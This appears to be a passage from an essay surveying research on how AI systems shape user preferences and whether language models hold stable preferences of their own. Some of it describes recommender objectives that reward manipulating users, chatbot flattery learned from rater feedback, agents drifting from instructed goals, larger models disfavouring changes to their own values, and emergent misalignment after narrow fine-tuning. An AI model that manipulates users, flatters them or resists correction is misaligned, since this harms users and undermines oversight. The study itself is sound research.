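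- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows state s if they take those actions.
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both of them receive.
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human learns θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, and T determines the next state.

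The human's preferences are exogenous because θ gets its value before anyone acts, and because T covers changes in the world but not in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static". The robot can learn about θ but cannot change it.

In the model, people have a reason to teach a robot instead of just letting it watch. In one example, the human first makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially knew nothing about θ and assumed this was her best action, it would infer that θ lies between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. She does better to make one of each. They are worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, but if the robot understands that she wants a mixture,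 it will make 50 of each, worth 50.

If living with so many paperclips makes her fonder of them, the robot has to treat her new behaviour as further evidence of what she wanted all along. A recommender built on this model might record a user choosing feed A thirty times and then feed B thirty times. If it treated the user's errors as random, it would infer that she had always been indifferent between the feeds, though she may never have been.

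### How much people change

Holding θ fixed does no harm if the recommender system doesn't change people's tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites several experiments as evidence that it does. In one, with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what an algorithm showed people shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Other research found that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied overall. Generative AI tools similarly reduce the variety of creative work across people, although they improve what each person produces.

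These results show that such systems influence people, but not all of the results show a change in what people want. Someone who writes gloomier posts may have the same preferences as before. Losing access to Facebook removes friends' posts and hours of screen time as well as the ranking algorithm, so the 2018 experiment cannot isolate the algorithm's effect. If a recommender shows everyone the same things, their consumption can converge while their tastes stay as different as before.

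Kanwal and Tran describe a long series of studies in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect is most common when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Recommender systems often show users things they have no settled opinion about, so choosing among them is likely to affect users' tastes. Some of the preferences a system infers from a user's later choices may therefore result from the first choices it steered her towards.

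### A reward that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions and a separate reward function R_θ for each value of θ. It also has the transition rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The system's action aₜ now affects what the user will want next as well as the state of the world.

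Carroll and colleagues use θ for the user's whole cognitive state, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. They informally define R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to her in that state. By this definition, a person who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten may have a new reward function, if the technique cannot distinguish a full stomach from a change of taste. They would prefer not to count such cases as changes in reward, but they doubt that any technique can separate preferences from everything else that influences what people say they want. They also question whether one "true" reward function lies behind the changing ones, and whether anyone could find it if it did.

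They say that a system influences the user if her values develop differently than they would under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence her if every policy that is optimal by that objective influences her.

Suppose a user values a week of feed A at 10 and a week of feed B at 6. After one week of B, she would permanently value B at 12 and A at 4. Her values would not change if she were left alone or shown only A. The table gives the value of ten weeks of each feed according to her original values, her changed values, and the values she would hold in each week.

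| Feed for ten weeks | Original values | Changed values | Values held at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 120 | 6 + 9 × 12 = 114 |

If her initial preferences count, the system should show her A. If the preferences she holds in each week count, it should show her B, because one poor week leads to nine very good ones. Her final preferences also favour B. If she sees A, she will keep her original values and at the end will rate the ten weeks at 100, but if she sees B, she will rate them at 120.

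The results for final and moment-by-moment preferences depend on comparing the changed user's 12 with the original user's 10, but the two sets of numbers have no common unit, just as David's and John's had none. If we halve the changed user's numbers, to 6 for B and 2 for A, ten weeks of B are worth 60 by both her final preferences and her preferences at the time, so the system should show her A on either view. Besides the user's preferences at each time, designers therefore need a way to compare how much each feed is worth to her before and after the change, which her two rankings do not provide.

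### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose values count | Feed chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | A | Can lock in the values she started with |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything | B | Gives the system free rein to change her |
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | B | Favours changing her if the horizon is long enough |
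| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her values improve faster than they would alone |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | A | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | A | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designers select | Depends on the set | Somebody has to select it |
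| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Depends on the value of inaction | May allow only inaction |

The real-time objective is closest to current practice in recommender systems that learn from clicks over long periods. Carroll and colleagues prove that changing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon if a permanent change would allow a higher average reward than the system can get without changing her. For the two feeds, the horizon must be longer than three weeks, since 6 + 12(n − 1) exceeds 10n only when n, the number of weeks, is above 3.

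A designer could therefore set a horizon of three weeks or less, but a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a clickbait feed is worth 11 to the user this week but leaves her so disillusioned that every feed is worth 5 from then on. A system with a one-week horizon will show her the clickbait, because 11 is more than the 10 she would get from A. With a ten-week horizon, it would show her A this week, because A brings 100 over the ten weeks and starting with clickbait brings at most 56.

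Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, is closest to the final-reward objective. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her. Carroll and colleagues see language models' tendency to flatter users as an example of the incentive this creates.

Using the user's initial values seems safer, because the system gains nothing if she comes to want something else, but the result depends on when the designers measure those values. If they measure them after a month of B, the system will show her B indefinitely. Retraining it may not help, because she will express the same preference again. The user may also stop holding her initial values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would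 hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he comes to dislike it.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow only influence that is clearly welcome. The system may follow a policy only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of values the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that no other improves on under some of those values without being worse under others. This avoids comparing the original user's ratings with the changed user's, but the outcome depends heavily on how good inaction is under each set of values.

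Suppose that if the system does nothing, the user gets an unsorted feed worth 5 a week by both her current and her changed values, or 50 over ten weeks. Ten weeks of A fail the test because they would be worth only 40 by her changed values, even though she would never have those values if the system showed her only A. Ten weeks of B pass, since they are worth 60 by her current values and 120 by her changed ones, even though she would now prefer A. If the unsorted feed is worth 9 a week, neither A, B nor any mixture of the two passes, so the system must do nothing.

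### The same mathematics with opposite answers

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general objective will give acceptable results in every case. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. In another, Diana is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to urge her to exercise, but if it does, she will feel energetic and be glad of the encouragement. Most people would favour Bob's original preference and Diana's later one. But the two cases have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, so an objective that depends only on those must treat them alike.

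Bob ends up with false beliefs and Diana does not, so one could object that the model leaves out this difference. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but they think it would be very hard to include everything relevant. Deciding what is relevant would also mean judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

We still have to make this judgement if we treat θ as part of the state and give the system one large, fixed reward function, as economists do when they add musical skill to a listener's utility function. Carroll and colleagues prove that any chosen objective can be written this way, provided the state includes the whole history, but someone must choose the objective first. The most natural version of the function scores each moment by the user's values at that moment, which is the real-time objective again.

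### What she would want on reflection

The choice would be easier if there were a good reason to prefer one set of values over the others. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. Carroll and colleagues classify extrapolated volition as a privileged reward and doubt that anyone could observe it, because no real person can be in that idealised state.

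This approach works best when a preference depends on a mistake. If B attracts the user with false rumours, she may lose interest once she learns they are false. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider such informed preferences a partial solution. They point out that values can also drift, or change because a person deliberately takes up a new way of life, and that the new values need not be better informed than the old ones.

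Critics of extrapolated volition object that its result may depend on the process of reflection. A person can be persuaded by different arguments depending on her mood and the order in which she hears them, and there is no standard way to make someone wiser while leaving the rest of her unchanged. We could test this with the two feeds by having the user reflect once with her original values and once with her changed ones. If she chose A both times, that would be good evidence that she really wants A, but if she endorsed whichever feed she already preferred, reflection would not have shown which one she really wants.

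Defenders reply that an AI should act where the results of reflection agree and hold back where they don't. They add that a result picked at random from many sensible procedures would still be far better than most futures. This is a good reply if the alternative is a disaster that every procedure would reject. It helps a recommender system less, because the procedures may disagree about the choice between A and B, and holding back could again mean doing nothing. If the AI also presents the arguments, it can influence the result by choosing their order, which makes reflection another way for the system to change θ.

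### Preferences about being changed

The user may also have preferences about how her preferences change. She might object to a feed that alters her tastes without her noticing, but welcome a course in music appreciation. Carroll and colleagues cannot express these preferences directly with their reward functions, and they suggest extending the model so that a reward function can also score a change from one set of values to another.

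In the feed example, suppose the user counts being changed by B as a one-off loss of c. Over ten weeks, the real-time reward is 114 with B and 100 without it, so the system will avoid changing her only if c is above 14. Over a year, the totals are 618 and 520, so c has to be above 98. A loss large enough to prevent the change over ten weeks may therefore be too small to prevent it over a longer period.

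Kanwal and Tran use limits instead of penalties. In their model, the system maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, but may use only policies that respect her "meta-preferences" about how it may change her. They also separate the algorithm's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options, because designers and institutions control the design.

One of their limits concerns conflict between four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. If D measures how much the layers disagree about what to do at time t, then D, discounted and added up over time, must stay below a tolerance ε:

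Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

Kanwal and Tran want this to bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments. But some of the measures they suggest for D are symmetric, so they give the same result whichever layer changes. Someone who wants to read books but spends her evenings scrolling would have less inner conflict if she read more, but also if she stopped caring about books, so a system could stay within the limit by weakening her values.

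Another limit is that the user, judging by her *final* values, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. After ten weeks of B, she would think any switch to A would have made things worse, so the system that changed her passes. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on damage to people's beliefs, and only those could rule out B. They present their model as a sketch, and it still needs an account of which influence counts as manipulation.

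*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general objection that corrections for bias or addiction, and meta-preferences too, depend on ideas about human flourishing and authenticity that a preference ordering does not contain. For example, the ordering cannot specify what counts as full information. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of gap between behaviour and wishes.

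Meta-preferences can also change. The original user may not want B to change her, while the changed user may be glad it did, so the designers again have to choose between them. This reply works best if people's attitudes to being changed are more stable than their other tastes. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that abstract values such as security and benevolence persist across cultures and over time, but such general values may not settle a choice between two feeds.

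### Norms and richer accounts of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, without assuming that it knew what its user wanted. It would help her understand the options in a hard choice without deciding which was best, and it would let her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating her. It might warn her that people who try B often lose their taste for A, and then let her choose.

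Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they apply a standard rather than report what they personally want. This seems true of the instructions raters receive, but a rater charmed by an answer may still call it helpful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using incomplete preferences, as Thornley does for shutdown. A system whose rewards depend on the user's instructions has a reason to steer her towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. It would lose that reason if it did not rank outcomes with different sequences of instructions against each other. If we treat the user's tastes the same way, the system would have no reason to change them, but also no reason to avoid changing them, since it would not rank ten weeks of A above ten weeks of B.

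Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, want to represent people's reasons as well as their choices. Putting a career before relationships looks the same in a preference ordering whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would distinguish lasting values from passing tastes and addictions, and record how a person's values support one another. They want institutions to use these models too, because otherwise the recommender system reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to an engagement figure, which the company then reduces to revenue.

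Knowing her reasons could settle some versions of the feed example. Suppose the user likes A because it keeps her in touch with friends, and B would replace that contact with arguments between strangers. If she comes to prefer B but still values friendship, we have a reason to think B has made her worse off. If A is jazz and B is folk music, her reasons may not favour either one, but the change also matters less. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran add that it lacks mechanisms for training or controlling a system.

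Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, also rejects preference satisfaction as the measure of value, because a system can become very good at meeting wants that it helped to create. Ruan would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting capacity to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Someone would have to choose that baseline and decide which capacities count.

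### The case for preferences

Preferences are often a good enough target for an AI system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn and optimise a reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Such a system is also less likely to change what its user cares about than one she uses for years.

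There is also a theoretical argument from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the pizza committee's utility function was a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Suppose the people an AI serves satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and share the same beliefs. If the AI also satisfies the axioms but follows norms that no weighted sum of their utility functions can represent, it will sometimes go against a preference they all share.

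Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that rational agents need not satisfy the axioms, and the buyer with gaps in her pizza preferences supports this reply. The theorem also takes each person's preferences as given. We could treat the original and changed users as two people and weight the original by w and the changed one by 1 − w. A would then be worth 6w + 4 a week and B 12 − 6w, so the system should show A if w is above two thirds. But the theorem does not determine w, and unlike David and John, these two people never exist at the same time.

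The best argument for preferences is that they protect people from those who write the norms. Under a norm against feeds like B, the system would refuse a user who understood what B would do to her and wanted it anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and they rely on agreement among the people affected to produce better ones. But those people also use recommender systems, which can influence what they are willing to accept, so norms that depend on their agreement are endogenous too. Still, one system can probably shift a single user's taste in feeds more easily than a rule that many people have debated in public.

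Norms still have an advantage when they govern how a system may influence people. Designers can require the system to disclose that feed B tends to change people's tastes, and to let users return to feed A, without deciding which feed is better. Within those rules, the system has to choose what to show the user today, and her preferences remain the most obvious guide.

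## Language models tested for stable preferences

A recommender system's user had preferences of some kind before using it, even if they later changed. It is less clear whether an AI system has preferences of its own. Researchers can test this more directly with a language model than with a twitching robot, because they can ask the model to choose between outcomes thousands of times and check whether its answers are consistent.

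### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

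A model may choose the kayak over another gift only seven times in ten, so a simple ranking would leave out part of what it does. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a horse has a mean of 1.2 and a kayak a mean of 0.2, both with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1, so the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the means and variances that best reproduce the observed answers.

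Mazeika and colleagues scored coherence by measuring how decisive each model was, how often its preferences among three outcomes were circular, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three scores improved with capability, which they measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

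More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Their utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

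Two numbers for each outcome, 1,000 in all, predict a model's choices across 124,750 pairs of outcomes. The fit could have been poor, and it was worse for the smaller models. These results are therefore not trivial, unlike Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, which contained as much information as the robot's wiring.

But a forced choice cannot show whether a model's preferences have gaps. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and found that counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit much better. However, the buyer who does not rank mushroom pizza against anchovy could behave the same way. Raising the sum slightly, say to $3,100, would help to distinguish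 indifference from a gap, as a small improvement did with the pizzas.

The most disturbing results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people of each nationality:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two nationalities have the same slope a, then N₁ lives of the first are worth N₂ lives of the second when N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.25, b₂ − b₁ is 0.58 and the two variances add up to 1. When the numbers of lives are equal, the model chooses the second nationality 72% of the time, but the exchange rate is about ten to one. A moderate preference produces a huge exchange rate if the model barely responds to the number of lives, so an extreme rate may reflect that insensitivity as much as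 favouritism.

### What a good fit leaves open

A utility function that fits a model's answers may not describe anything inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues looked for internal evidence by training linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's activity as it reads a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

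The network therefore contains enough information to work out the utilities, but it may not use that information to choose. The information may not even concern the model's own preferences. A network trained on human writing can represent the fact that people prefer $500,000 to $10, and a probe could be detecting this. A stronger test would be to change the quantity that the probe measures and see whether the model's choices change to match.

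Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that one network can produce many utility functions. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The network was the same each time, so each utility function depended on the instructions as well as the network. The default assistant, which answers when no character is assigned, may be another such role, though a fairly stable one.

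If a model wants an outcome, one would also expect it to work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the forced choices and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

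Entries with a preferred outcome at stake won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make an effort. The models also responded to some consequences, as an entry that would fund something generally harmful if it won beat one with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or developers may have trained them to do good work whatever the reward. The effect of harmful causes is evidence against the first explanation, though a model trained to avoid helping with harm might react to the mere mention of it. The second explanation is plausible. In either case, a ranking that predicts a model's answers to questions about outcomes may not predict how hard it will work to bring those outcomes about.

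Preferences about the work itself may have more influence on behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also almost always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they produced when free to write anything, which Wang and colleagues call a preference for "leisure". Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain either result, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and the leisure tasks have little to do with what the later stages of training reward.

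These are revealed preferences in Samuelson's sense, and Wang and colleagues deliberately define a preference as a disposition to choose. Their results are better evidence of what a model will do than its answers to hypothetical questions about receiving kayaks. But under this definition, the results cannot show whether the preference for metaphors is separate from the mechanism that selects them.

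### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affected the utilities of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and put pages of software code before the questions. The fitted utilities stayed much the same.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The overall order of the 50 outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

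In a parallel experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models in both experiments. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog, and for none in the other settings.

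The exchange rates warrant some caution because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero, so the ratio between two outcomes can vary widely when one is worth little more than no change. This affects the most extreme ratios more than the typical one.

A more basic objection is that a model drafting a Reddit post may choose what suits the post, just as a speechwriter can argue for a policy without supporting it. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The same doubt applies to the questions asked without a task in *Utility Engineering*, since a model's answers may also reflect expectations about people who ask it to choose between a kayak and a horse. Trhlik and colleagues found that the setting with no task differed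 from the others more than any setting except Reddit did, so it was not a neutral average of them.

Other experiments find that models' answers also depend on the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used a scale with no neutral answer, obtained a ranking of countries similar to that of Mazeika and colleagues, and concluded that such rankings are largely products of the way researchers ask. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later benefits. Several families of models often reversed their choice when the two options swapped places, especially over periods of one to five years. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the advice models gave about risky decisions when the prompt described the same odds as gains or as losses. The advice differed between the two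 wordings in 34.32% of comparisons, against 7.12% when the model received the same wording again. An expected utility maximiser would give the same advice under both wordings, though these models were advising someone else rather than choosing for themselves.

### Small improvements and circular preferences

If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to look for inconsistencies among closely related options. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

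On average, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They recognised an improvement but often did not carry it over to other comparisons. A model might prefer the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, a circle like the traveller's.

This result is compatible with the rate of circular preferences in *Utility Engineering*, which was below 1%. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts usually differ greatly, so a model is unlikely to rank them in a circle. Ajayi and colleagues tested small differences, where mistakes are easier to make. Trhlik and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a stable overall order and unstable details.

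In the test by Ajayi and colleagues, a sequence fails if the model's preference dips even once, however steadily it rises otherwise. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, because its preference never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of sequences with a statistically clear trend, 58%. Its preferences were notably flat across the seven versions. Flat preferences could be reasonable if even the best version was not good enough to change most of the model's choices, but the high score is then weaker evidence of coherence than it seems.

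The evidence on whether more capable models have more coherent preferences is mixed. Wang and colleagues confirmed the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that circular preferences become rarer as models become more capable, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the small model with reasoning outscored both larger versions without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

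If "sufficiently optimised" means highly competent on an independent measure, the first two sets of results support Yudkowsky's thesis, at least for large differences between outcomes. But they do not support the usual explanation for it. According to coherence arguments, optimisation will remove circular preferences because they lead to losses, and probably none of these models ever lost anything by having circular preferences among a kayak, a horse and a parrot.

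It seems more likely that larger models learn a more consistent picture of what people value from the text they train on. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, and suggest overlapping training data as the cause. The models' coherence would then come largely from human writing, and so would much of what they prefer. This would make their preferences endogenous to training, even if no training step was designed to produce them.

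### Agents that lose hold of a goal

Developers also give language models written goals in the instructions at the start of a task. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent's behaviour departs from those instructions over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of the problem, found that strongly emphasising the goal could almost eliminate drift in one setting, but was not enough when the agent had first spent time on an instrumental goal, one pursued as a means to something else.

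Distance from the instructions, which grows as the text gets longer, could not explain the drift alone. Drift was lower when the researchers replaced the earlier phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the unit of text a model processes. It was higher when they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They concluded that the agent was mostly continuing a pattern in the text.

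*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models as stock traders instructed to maximise a hedge fund's profits. The models usually kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

Omohundro expected an agent to protect its goal because it would judge any change by the goal it already had. A trader that did this would notice that the earlier trades in the inherited record did not serve its instructions, and would return to making profits. The models behaved more like the person in Leibo and colleagues' theory, who works out what someone like her does from her memories of what she has done, although the models' memories were of another agent's actions.

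*Inherited Goal Drift* points out that resistance to drift is not always desirable, because an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, particularly when the reversal was severe. They add that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. A model can say it dislikes such changes and still follow a drifting record without noticing.

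### Inconsistent errors

An agent can fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

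A model can become more accurate and more "incoherent" at once. Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which A is correct, and we score each attempt by its squared distance from the correct answer. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second model answers A half the time and otherwise picks B, C or D at random. Its error is 1, of which 1/3 is bias and 2/3 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.67. A third model answers A 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes in the same way. Its error is only 0.2, but its error-incoherence is 0.93.

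Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When they split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate, which suggests that the rise doesn't simply reflect harder questions needing longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

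Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably.

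Some measures made the models more consistent. Letting them reason longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, even though attempts that happened to run long were more incoherent. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo an action and try again.

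Error-incoherence and incoherence in the expected-utility sense are separate properties. Error-incoherence is measured over repeated attempts at the same task and requires a correct answer, whereas coherence in the expected-utility sense concerns choices between different options, none of which has to be correct. The traveller who takes the same three taxis every time has circular preferences, but if the correct plan was to stay in Berkeley, her error-incoherence is 0 because she always makes the same mistake. Conversely, an expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between two answers may choose between them at random, and if one of them is wrong, its errors will be inconsistent. So the largest models in *Utility Engineering* can have few circular preferences while models in *The Hot Mess of AI* make inconsistent mistakes on hard tasks.

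Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their first reason is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The strength of this reason depends on how good AI becomes at correcting itself. Their second reason is that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all the systems that could produce such a series. This reason is weak, because systems that play good chess are also a tiny fraction, and engineers build those by searching for them. The frontier models in these experiments date from 2025, and the tasks that made them inconsistent may be easy for later models.

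The prediction also assumes that developers train AI systems towards the right objective. In these experiments the correct answers were clear, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if an objective is wrong, the resulting bias will account for most of the remaining error as other errors shrink. A more capable model would then do the wrong thing more reliably.

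### Training that changes more than it was meant to

Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model a utility function of their choosing, based on the judgement of a simulated citizens' assembly. Llama 3.3 70B answered as citizens with profiles from American census data, and six of these citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome with the same probability as the assembly. A second term in the training objective kept the network's internal activity close to what it had been before training.

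Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political bias also fell visibly, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that the change generalised. But the test questions were new pairings of outcomes from the same set of 373, so the 90.6% does not measure how well the model applies the assembly's values to new kinds of outcome. Training changed the model's ranking, but most of its answers to open questions still did not follow that ranking. It named the option with the highest fitted utility 30% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

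The target may not have been a utility function. Majority votes can be circular, as those of Alice, Bob and Carol's board were, and different citizens may have voted on different questions. If the votes are circular, a model with a utility function cannot agree with all of them. The developers' first decision, to ask an assembly and count its votes, had already helped determine which preferences the model would acquire.

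Training can also change values that it does not target. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on narrow material, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

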